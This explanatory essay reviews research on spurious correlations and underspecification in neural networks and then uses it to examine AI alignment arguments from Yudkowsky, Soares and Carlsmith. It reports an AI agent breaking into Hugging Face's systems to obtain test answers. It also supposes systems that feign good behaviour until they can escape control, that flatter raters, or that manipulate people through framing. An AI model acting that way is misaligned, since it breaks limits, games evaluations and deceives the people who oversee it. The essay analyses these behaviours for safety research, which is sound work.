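If developers already suspect a cue, they can label it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds pictures for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell water birds from land birds. Most birds appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land.

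The type of bird and the type of background together define four groups. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which those 56 pictures hardly affect. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimized the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | group g].

At first this helped less than one might expect, because a large network can memorize 56 pictures. Once it has, its training loss is close to zero in every group and the new objective has nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. The table gives accuracy on new pictures.

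| | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Worst-group training, average | Worst-group training, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained until it fits everything | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The same limit on memorization had opposite effects on the two kinds of training. A network that cannot memorize the exceptions must either get them wrong or learn a rule that covers them. With ordinary training, the network got them wrong because there were so few. Worst-group training forced it to learn a rule that covered them, and it classified 86 percent of the worst group correctly on new pictures. The data already contained the pictures needed to teach the better rule, but ordinary training gave them too little weight.

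### Features that a network has learned but outweighs

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested whether networks that classify birds by their background have also learned to recognize the birds. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested them on pictures with the background replaced by plain grey.

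| Background matches the bird in training | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95 percent of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always | 38.4% | 94.0% |

In the last row, no training picture showed a bird against the wrong background, so the training pictures fit both rules exactly. The network failed on most pictures in the worst group, yet it recognized the same kinds of bird almost perfectly when the background gave no clue. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that its score for a picture was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. It had learned both cues, and on mismatched pictures the background often outweighed the bird.

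This suggests repairing a classifier by retraining only its last layer, which takes little computation. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent, slightly above the 91.4 percent that they list for worst-group training. Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. Some loss is unsurprising, because the background helps predict the label when it matches the label in most pictures.

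The networks had already been trained on ImageNet and may have learned to recognize birds there. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was easy to classify, while the bottom half showed the intended cue, which was harder. When the halves always matched in training, the networks used only the top and got every mismatched picture in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still recover the intended cue from the networks' features if the bottom half showed other digits or items of clothing. It was unreliable for cars and trucks unless a small share of the training pictures had mismatched halves.

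So a network sometimes fails to learn the intended feature at all, and the texture experiments also suggest this. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 on the repainted ImageNet pictures, and the share of answers that followed shape rose from 21 to 34 percent. Training the whole network on those pictures had raised it to 81 percent. The last layer therefore accounts for only part of the preference for texture.

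Some methods train without group labels, but nearly all of them still use those labels to choose their settings, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out. One such method trains a first model, treats the examples this model gets wrong as probable exceptions, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. On Waterbirds, it reached 86.7 percent accuracy on the worst group when researchers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, but only 62.5 percent when they chose them by average accuracy.

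### Training several predictors and choosing one

People can label only the cues they have thought of. An alternative is to train several predictors that all fit the data but differ from one another, then ask a person which is right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a version called DivDis. It requires new photographs in which the cues point to different answers, but these can be unlabelled at first.

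Suppose the labelled photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled ones show all four combinations of animal and background equally often. DivDis trains one network with two output layers, or heads. Both heads must classify the labelled photographs correctly, and their answers on the unlabelled ones should be statistically independent.

| Unlabelled photograph | Head that uses the animal | Head that uses the background |
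|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow |

The training penalizes mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled photographs for which the first head answers a and the second answers b, the mutual information is

Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))].

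Two heads that both used the animal would always agree, which would give 1 bit. For the heads in the table, each of the four pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time, so the logarithm in every term is log₂ 1 and the total is zero. Four rules fit the training photographs, because a rule can assign either "cow" or "camel" to each of the two new combinations. Of the six pairs of these rules, only "animal" with "background" gives zero.

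Penalizing mutual information works better than rewarding disagreement would. One head could disagree with the other on every new photograph by using the same feature and reversing the answers. Mutual information is as high for exact opposites as for exact copies, so the penalty discourages both.

A person then labels the photographs on which the heads disagree most. In this example, one label is enough, because if the person labels a cow on sand as a cow, the first head is right. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels for two heads, but in an experiment with paired digits and vehicles, one well-chosen label was enough.

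On Waterbirds with every mismatched picture removed from the labelled training set, the selected DivDis head scored 82.4 percent on the worst group. Two networks trained separately in the ordinary way scored 34.8 percent when combined, and picking the better of the two raised this only to 36.0 percent. Both had evidently learned much the same shortcut, so neither was a good choice. DivDis with 4 labels also did better than last-layer retraining with 128.

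DivDis had weaker results when the task was to identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with sex as the misleading cue. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for the two-round method with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. Without group labels to guide its settings, the two-round method fell to 40.6 percent, while DivDis stayed at 55.0 percent.

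Two heads can also be too few. Teney and colleagues trained models to respond to different small changes in the input, and they report that photographs often contain many more than two predictive features. Most of the mathematically possible models are useless because they differ only in how they treat changes that never occur in real photographs, so Teney and colleagues restricted the models to changes like those in natural pictures. The number of different models that can then be trained roughly measures how underspecified the task is.

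Someone still has to choose which cue the model should use, and the right choice depends on the task. Shape is usually the right cue for naming a bird. Colour or texture may be better for traffic signs or medical images.

### Keeping several versions of a concept

A system already in use may meet cases in which cues that used to occur together no longer do. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart was accompanied by permanent unconsciousness and the decay of the brain. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart and restart it. A police system that used the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing patients who had survived their operations.

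Franklin and colleagues call this model splintering, and they call the response to it concept extrapolation. The system should detect that the features have separated and identify which versions of the concept fit its past examples. It can then have a person choose which version to use, or act in a way acceptable under all of them.

Noticing the split is hard when many features fit the training labels. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, Armstrong describes pictures of one handwritten digit above another, labelled "zero" when both are zeros and "one" when both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds of features a model could use. New unlabelled pictures can reveal which distinctions have begun to matter. If they show a zero above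 a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, and if they show digits split down the middle, it is between left and right. The pictures don't reveal which side of each distinction people care about.

Armstrong, Gorman and three colleagues tried a version of the method in the game where the usual agent runs past the coin to the end of the level. As *CoinRun* describes, their agent first explored 50 altered levels without reward. An algorithm compared what the agent saw there with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training, and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. One agent then pursued the average of the two goals. Another pursued the coin, which a person had picked after looking at a typical scene for each goal. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 altered levels.

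| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right regardless | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues both goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal a person chose | 71.7% |

The last agent also practised in the altered levels, but only for 100,000 steps after 200 million steps of original training, so practice alone probably does not explain the gain. It also turned back for coins that the ordinary agent had passed. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. We can't tell how many of those misses were due to the difficulty of the levels, because there was no comparison agent that had received real rewards for coins in those places. The algorithm is proprietary to Armstrong and Gorman's company, Aligned AI, so the result is hard for others to check.

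An agent in this game could easily pursue both goals by collecting the coin and then going to the end. The two definitions of death are less compatible. A system that avoided everything that counted as death under either one would forbid heart transplants, so this kind of caution is safe only when doing nothing does little harm.

Asking a person also has limits. Armstrong says some concepts have one clear successor, as when a car gets a new colour and is still a car, while others have several. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how people feel heat. When a concept has several successors, the person answering the system's question is deciding how to extend the concept.

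### Steering what a language model learns

Fine-tuning a language model raises the same problem, and the remedies researchers have tried for emergent misalignment also need outside information. The penalty Soligo and colleagues used to keep bad advice confined to medicine is useful only if the original model behaves as people want on every other subject. Nadaf's method of blocking the reckless-speaker pattern doesn't have this requirement, but he had to name the unwanted concept in advance, and blocking it also removed the narrow lesson.

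Developers can also supply the missing information by stating the reason for an example. Describing insecure code as course material helped with GPT-4o but not with the smaller model that Nadaf tested. A remedy can also introduce a new shortcut. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, the shortcut was the length of the safe answers, and finding it required someone to think of comparing lengths.

### Who supplies the missing information

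These methods work only if someone knows which distinction matters or can judge new cases correctly. Group labels and blocked concepts require knowing the distinction. Diverse predictors and concept extrapolation require correct judgments of new cases, which are easier to get, because a person who has never thought about backgrounds can still recognize a cow on a beach. Training that searches for levels with high regret also requires correct judgments, since the reward in those levels has to be right.

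Environment labels just record where the data came from, and they help only if the misleading cue varies between those sources. Even then, the results for the coloured digits suggest that someone may need correct answers from the new environment to choose the settings.

The second kind of knowledge is lacking where people are easily misled. Suppose one predictor has learned "honest", another has learned "convincing to the rater", and they disagree about a persuasive falsehood. DivDis would correctly choose this case for a person to label. If that person believes the falsehood, the label will lead DivDis to select the wrong predictor.

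## From the experiments to conclusions about alignment

Some alignment researchers conclude from findings like these that developers cannot rely on training to give a powerful AI system the concepts people want it to have. The argument has four premises:

1. Training data fit many extensions of a human concept.
2. Something other than human judgement selects the one a system learns.
3. Powerful systems will meet cases in which those extensions differ.
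4. Some of those differences would do grave harm.

An early version of this argument came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI. Bill Hibbard had suggested giving AI systems the goal of making people smile, which they could learn from pictures. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* recounts that he later imagined a network trained on a million pictures labelled "happiness" or "not happiness". If none of them showed a molecular smiley face, he argued, nobody could assume that the network would classify one as people would.

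In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that standard tests can't provide assurance that widely used, generally intelligent systems are safe, because networks that do equally well in training can generalize differently.

The four premises do not by themselves imply a disaster, because a system's concept might differ from people's only where little is at stake. A disaster requires a case that the system actually meets, that it gets wrong, and in which the mistake does great damage. If there are n such high-stakes cases and each has an independent chance q of going wrong, the chance of at least one disaster is

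1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1 percent for 100 cases and 63 percent for 10,000. The cases would not be independent, because copies of one system would share many mistakes, but the formula shows why reliability that is good enough for sorting photographs might not be good enough here.

### Knowing a concept and being guided by it

A system might not know how people would extend a concept, or it might know and act on something else. A con artist, for example, knows what honesty is but deceives people anyway. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the second possibility with an older phrase, "the genie knows but doesn't care." We could test a model's knowledge by asking it whether people would call a certain statement honest. To test whether it acts on the concept, we would have to see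 what it does when honesty gets in the way of its task.

An image classifier outputs only a label, so this distinction hardly applies to it. Other experiments are more relevant to one claim than to the other.

| Finding | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Medical networks used the hospital or the side markers as cues | Neither claim separately, because a label is the only output |
| The CoinRun agent ran past the coin | Neither claim separately, because training gave no sign of which goal people intended |
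| Reward models from different pretraining runs preferred different answers | Knowledge of what people prefer |
| Networks made different visual mistakes from people | Knowledge, but only weakly, since misperceiving a cow is not misunderstanding the word |
| A network that classified birds by background could recognize them against plain grey | Guidance, because it had learned the right feature but gave another more weight |
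| Language models could detect grammatical features before they tended to rely on them | Guidance |
| Models trained on bad medical advice became harmful on other subjects | Guidance, because they had behaved well on those subjects before |

The bird classifier is only an analogy, because having a useful feature requires much less than knowing how people use a word. None of these experiments asked a model how people would judge an unfamiliar case and then checked what the same model did in that case. The experiments show that a model can have information without using it, but they don't show how often this happens with a concept such as honesty.

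### What the data leave open

The premise that training data fit many ways of extending a concept to new cases is secure for a network trained only on labelled photographs. For a language model, whether the premise holds depends on which data we mean. Pretraining text contains court judgments about consent, arguments about white lies and complaints about misleading advertisements. Such text shows a great deal about how people apply these concepts in difficult cases, so a model trained on it is less likely to be ignorant of what people mean.

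Which concepts guide the model's behaviour depends more on later training, which uses far fewer examples and ratings, and these can fit both "honest" and "convincing to the rater". A model could therefore have plenty of evidence about what honesty means but very little training that favours being honest over seeming honest. The premise that training data leaves concepts undetermined is more plausible as a claim about what guides the model's behaviour than as a claim about its knowledge.

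The premise about selection also needs qualifying, because a language model's inductive bias comes partly from human writing, even though it is not human judgement. Carlsmith contrasts this with natural selection, which could not have given our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Language models acquire concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early in training, which he thinks makes those concepts more likely to shape the models' motives.

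The experiments on grammar support this, because more pretraining led models to prefer the rule that linguists had in mind. But a concept's presence in human writing doesn't make it the one developers want. Models had also learned the pattern for a reckless speaker before any harmful fine-tuning, and a list of old bird names was enough to make a model talk like someone from the nineteenth century. Carlsmith's definition of "human-like" allows for this. By his definition, a machine that wanted only paperclips would have human-like motives if it meant what people mean by "paperclip".

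He also cites research that finds recognizable human concepts inside models, but he warns that researchers are more likely to notice and report patterns they can recognize.

### Whether the world corrects mistaken values

Factual mistakes tend to become apparent. If a model has learned the wrong melting point for an alloy, the parts it designs will fail, and it can trace the failures back to that number. It doesn't need a supervisor to do this, because knowing the right melting point helps with almost any goal it might have.

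Mistaken values may have no such check. If raters slightly preferred flattering answers, a model might come to value a mixture of kindness and flattery. It might detect this, but whether it treated the flattery as a defect would depend on its existing values. Similarly, someone who craves sugar may go on a diet because illness would interfere with their plans, but hardly anyone gives up contraception on learning that natural selection favoured reproduction.

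The same difference affects training. Almost any task rewards a better understanding of the world, even if its designers made mistakes. Only signals from people reward the right values, so errors in those signals teach the wrong ones. If raters prefer pleasing answers to sincere ones, a model that flatters them will score higher than a sincere one. This would be a structural failure, like the one with the coloured digits, because the data would favour the wrong rule instead of fitting both rules equally well.

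A learner can also discard a factual concept that no longer helps, as chemists dropped phlogiston when they found a better account of burning. But a system meant to protect people can't drop "people" from its goals just because a description in terms of atoms makes better predictions. It has to decide what counts as a person under the new description, and no experiment can test that decision the way one can test a claim about a melting point.

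This is a strong reason to expect values to be harder to teach than facts, but it mainly supports the claim about guidance. What people would call honest is a fact about people, and a model can check its predictions against what they say. A model that wanted to follow people's usage would therefore have a reason to correct its concept of honesty. But developers would still have to give it that desire, and nothing in the world would correct the desire if they got it slightly wrong.

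For contested concepts, even knowledge is hard to check. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* concerns how people would extend their concepts after reflection, which may differ from their first answers. Carlsmith points out that ethics never gets the kind of empirical feedback that forecasts get when they eventually turn out right or wrong. A survey can show where people agree, but not whether they are right.

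The argument also concerns how long a flaw lasts, not how much damage it does. A slight but permanent tendency to flatter might be only irritating. As long as people can examine and retrain a system, they provide an outside check on its values, although retraining can introduce new shortcuts, as when the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones.

### How unfamiliar the dangerous cases will be

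Carlsmith's first essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that current systems may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but argue that a superintelligent system would meet them constantly, because it would understand more and have more options. They compare this to contraception, which revealed a gap between what people want and what natural selection had favoured.

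At some point, a powerful system may get its first real opportunity to do grave harm. Developers can't safely test it by giving it that opportunity, so they have to infer what it will do from its behaviour in less dangerous situations.

Carlsmith questions whether this step has to be large. Developers could increase a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly before giving it any. They could also keep training it on the tasks it does after deployment. If reviewers check a random sample of its work, the unchecked cases come from the same distribution as the checked ones, and the system may have no way to tell them apart.

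Random checks can still miss rare cases. Suppose one task in 100,000 offers a dangerous option, and reviewers check 1 percent of 10 million tasks. About 100 such tasks would exist, and the reviewers would see only one on average. They could check riskier tasks more often, but they would need a way to recognize them.

Developers could also train systems on the critical decisions. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests including choices about whether to evade human control and how to run the world if the opportunity arises. This resembles adding CoinRun levels in which the coin is not at the end. The paper warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. Good behaviour in invented scenarios is also consistent with more than one rule, since a system that recognized the scenarios as invented could behave well in them and differently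 when the opportunity was real.

### Searching for the extreme case

Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* (2016) that a strong optimizer will seek out unfamiliar cases, not just meet them by chance. For example, if a machine tries to produce as many smiles as possible, the best plan makes each smile as small as possible. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes. A strange result is therefore much more likely than if the machine picked at random among the things that count as smiles.

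Giving the machine a modest target may not solve this. Suppose it scores 1 if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Water beyond four buckets can't improve the score, but building extra machines to keep refilling the cauldron might raise the chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. A machine that maximizes its expected score would build them. Even a machine that accepts any plan with a 99.9 percent chance of success could choose an extreme one if part of its planning ranked the acceptable plans by another measure, such as how little computer storage they used.

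How much a search magnifies mistakes depends on what kind of mistakes there are. Suppose a system gives each plan a score equal to its true value plus an independent error. Both are bell-shaped with an average of zero, and the errors have a tenth of the spread of the true values. The expected share of the winning score that comes from error is then

0.1² / (1 + 0.1²),

or about 1 percent, however many plans the system considers.

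Suppose a scoring rule rates plans exactly, except that one plan in every million is worthless but scores higher than any good plan. A search of 10,000 random plans has about a 1 percent chance of including such a plan. A search of 10 million will almost certainly include one and choose it. The scoring rule is equally accurate in both searches, but the larger search is far more likely to end in a worthless plan.

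Image classifiers make rare but serious errors of this kind. An attacker can use the same gradient calculation used in training to find tiny pixel changes that increase the loss. The resulting picture, called an adversarial example, looks the same to a person, but the classifier may confidently give it the wrong label.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay, discusses whether better training can get rid of adversarial examples. It describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a network learned to separate points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no mistakes on 10 million new points. But its boundary was an ellipsoid, and most of its axes had the wrong length, so some points on the spheres were on the wrong side. Random tests missed these points, but a deliberate search could find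 them.

In 2018, Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would continue to have such "weird squiggles" in their boundaries, which a powerful intelligence could find. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that training on adversarial examples would probably solve the problem, given a large enough network and enough data. This method looks for the weights θ that achieve

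min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)].

Here δ is a change to the picture x, ε limits the size of the change, and y is the correct label. For each picture, an adversary finds the most harmful change within that limit, and the network then learns to classify the altered picture correctly.

Some experiments favour Christiano's view. After Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits this way, fooling it required changes that people could understand, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make it look like a 4 or a 7.

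Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo found something similar with photographs. They trained networks to withstand changes of up to size 10, on a scale where two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. They searched for changes of up to size 30 that altered the networks' answers, and found that those changes also altered what people reported seeing after viewing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of size 30 had no effect on people. The training had therefore brought the networks' boundaries closer to those of human vision.

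This method is harder to apply to a system that chooses plans. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that it needs both a limit on the adversary's changes and correct labels for the altered inputs. A system searching through everything it could do has no such limit, and people may not know the correct labels. The experiment also showed that a precise search can mislead people, so a person's approval is weaker evidence that a plan is good if the plan came from such a search.

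The researcher Katja Grace notes that image generators easily produce realistic human faces. Nobody had to tell them that faces have nostrils, so learned concepts can capture details that a programmer might forget. But generating a typical face is different from searching for whatever scores highest as a face, and the experiments on reward models are closer to such a search. Picking the highest-scoring of just 16 answers was enough to favour ones that the reward model overrated. The failure was mild, but it shows that a search doesn't have to be superhuman to find a reward model's errors.

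Carlsmith replies that developers can use a concept without maximizing it. Recognizing an unfamiliar cat probably requires less precision than finding the most cat-like picture possible. Similarly, a system could use its concept of honesty to reject dishonest plans without trying to be as honest as possible. Carlsmith reports that requests for a maximally cat-like picture produce reasonable results. He adds that searching for the picture with the highest cat score might be a better test, since a model may not produce the picture it would score highest, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them.

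Using honesty as a filter reduces the pressure on the concept but does not remove it. Suppose a system looks for the most profitable plan among those it classifies as honest. If a deceptive plan passes the filter, the deception may make it especially profitable, and the system will tend to choose it. Carlsmith accepts that this is a problem, but points out that it would also affect a system with a perfectly human concept of honesty, which might find a harmful plan that involved no lies. A more accurate concept of honesty would not fix that failure, because it would come from relying on honesty to rule out every harmful plan.

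### Imperfect and catastrophic generalization

Carlsmith's main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares, in their book, infer catastrophe too quickly from imperfect generalization. He accepts that a small flaw in a system's values could ruin the future if the system optimized the whole world for those values without limit. But he thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions and don't seize power, which leaves more room for error. Such a system could have strange motives and still follow instructions in the dangerous situations it actually meets, or it could fail to follow them in some odd way that doesn't involve seeking power.

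He compares this to image classification. Classifiers can be fooled by pictures that would not fool a person, which suggests that they work differently from human vision. Yet they can be reliable enough for practical use, even on unfamiliar pictures. Choosing a plan that fits a person's instructions might be similar to choosing a picture that contains a cat. The comparison assumes that the training labels are accurate and that the system isn't deliberately misleading its testers.

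The evidence on classifiers is more mixed than this comparison suggests. Accuracy on familiar data often predicted accuracy on new data, but not for the tissue classifiers at a new hospital. Classifiers therefore don't always fail on unfamiliar inputs, but someone has to measure their reliability for each kind of change. Carlsmith acknowledges that he is not an expert on this evidence and that a system capable of destroying the world would have to meet a far higher standard.

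He also imagines two AI systems that are equally honest in training. One is guided by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a similar concept that gives different answers in some unusual cases. The second system is not necessarily dangerous, because schmonesty might agree with honesty in all the cases that matter. Two people can likewise disagree about unusual cases of honesty and both be trustworthy.

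Research on human concepts gives this some support, since people seem to have many versions of common animal concepts and still understand each other. But those versions may differ only in what people associate with the animals. People also share bodies and much of their upbringing, so their differences may be a poor guide to those between a person and a machine.

Carlsmith argues that the case for catastrophe is missing an important step. He says nobody has shown that slightly changing the rules that make a system accept correction, without changing its behaviour in training, would probably lead it to seek power. Slightly wrong long-term goals are dangerous because power is useful for achieving almost any long-term outcome. A system that only tries to choose the most honest action, or the most "schmonest" one by some slightly different standard, doesn't have the same reason to take over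 the world.

This is a fair criticism, but the lack of an argument for danger is not evidence of safety. The experiments also give some reason to think that small differences in training can have large effects. In one model, describing the same insecure code as course material largely prevented broad misalignment. But this changed the data, while Carlsmith is asking about two rules that fit the same data.

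He also argues that people who count a system's bad behaviour as evidence against alignment should count its good behaviour as evidence for it. The known failures mostly involved goals that people can recognize, such as finishing a task, and he had seen no especially worrying case of a system going rogue for a truly alien goal. A commenter replies that even a system pursuing only reward would have reason to behave well until it could escape control. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of alignment unless the tests can distinguish an aligned system from one that pursues only reward.

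More recently, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test. This fits Carlsmith's description of a system pursuing a recognizable goal too far, and it shows that a goal doesn't have to be alien to cause harm. The agent very probably knew enough to predict that the company would object, so the failure seems to lie more in what guided its actions than in what it knew.

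### Models that can discuss a concept and ask questions

Unlike an image classifier, a current language model can raise the question of whether a plywood cow counts as a cow and explain why people might disagree. Some results from small classifiers are therefore less relevant to language models. For example, a network's reliance on small-scale detail in photographs is weak evidence about how a language model understands consent. The more general problem of underspecification still applies, because later training can reward behaviour that fits several rules, regardless of what the model has learned about them.

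Asking for clarification helps only if the model recognizes that a case is unclear. A classifier that has learned "animal on grass" instead of "cow" won't treat a horse in a meadow as an unclear case. Similarly, a model that acts on the rule "said yes" may treat an agreement made under pressure as ordinary consent, even if it could explain the difference if asked.

The answer also depends on how the model describes the case. "She signed after two meetings" and "she signed after her manager twice threatened to dismiss her" could both be true of the same event. A person who hears only the first description will probably see no problem. The model's choice of details would then cause the mistake, even though the person understands consent well.

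Training also shapes whether and how a model asks questions. Gopher, for instance, had learned to ask a question even when it needed no information. A model that knows a person would object, but doesn't act on that knowledge, might avoid asking or phrase the question to get agreement. The ability to discuss concepts therefore does more to fill gaps in a model's knowledge than to ensure that the model acts on what it knows.

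Carlsmith describes a more extreme version of the problem, which he attributes to Yudkowsky. Suppose a machine that maximizes paperclips has to ask us whether each object is a paperclip. A strong search would then look for boundary cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes". Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand as much optimization as a particular system applies to it. A system that occasionally checks with a person applies much less optimization to "ask" than one that reorganizes the world to collect as many approvals as possible.

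He also thinks many difficult cases have lower stakes. If a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is a doubtful example of life, the features that make it doubtful may also make it matter less. Many of the worst things a system could do, such as killing people or lying about its motives, are easy to recognize without a precise theory of harm or honesty.

### The exception of manipulation

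Carlsmith makes an exception for some concepts, and manipulation is his main example. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but people disagree about whether an emotional appeal is. A highly capable AI system would face such questions constantly, because it could predict people's reactions far better than any teacher or advertiser can. He thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems ended up systematically manipulating people.

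In these cases, the system may be unable to ask for help because the situation is too complicated for people to understand or there isn't enough time. The question itself can also be manipulative. Suppose the system knows that people will approve a plan if it is explained one way and refuse if it is explained another way. By choosing the explanation, the system largely chooses the answer, so people's reply can't settle whether the plan respects their judgement.

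Past usage may not settle the question either, because nobody has had to apply "manipulation" to a speaker with such abilities. This is Waismann's problem of open texture, with much higher stakes than in most of his examples. Carlsmith argues that such systems must do "human-like philosophy", which means extending concepts in ways people would endorse after reflection. He avoids calling this "correct" philosophy because there may be no objectively right way to extend some concepts. People might also endorse different answers, so someone would have to decide whose reflection the system should follow.

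He divides the task into capability and disposition, which closely match knowing and being guided. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of human-like philosophy, but thinks it is harder to make them use it. Timing also matters, because an earlier system might influence people very effectively before it could judge well which kinds of influence they would accept.

For concepts like manipulation, Carlsmith is less willing to accept small differences than he was for honesty and schmonesty. Such differences matter most in borderline cases, which can have very high stakes when manipulation is involved. The comparison with image classifiers is also weaker here, because people can usually label an unfamiliar photograph of a cat correctly but may have no reliable label for a new form of persuasion.

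Carlsmith suggests postponing many of the hardest philosophical questions. Developers could first build systems that avoid obviously dangerous behaviour, then use them to study how to make later systems reason more like people. He worries that this will not work for manipulation, because the systems helping with the research would already be able to manipulate the researchers.
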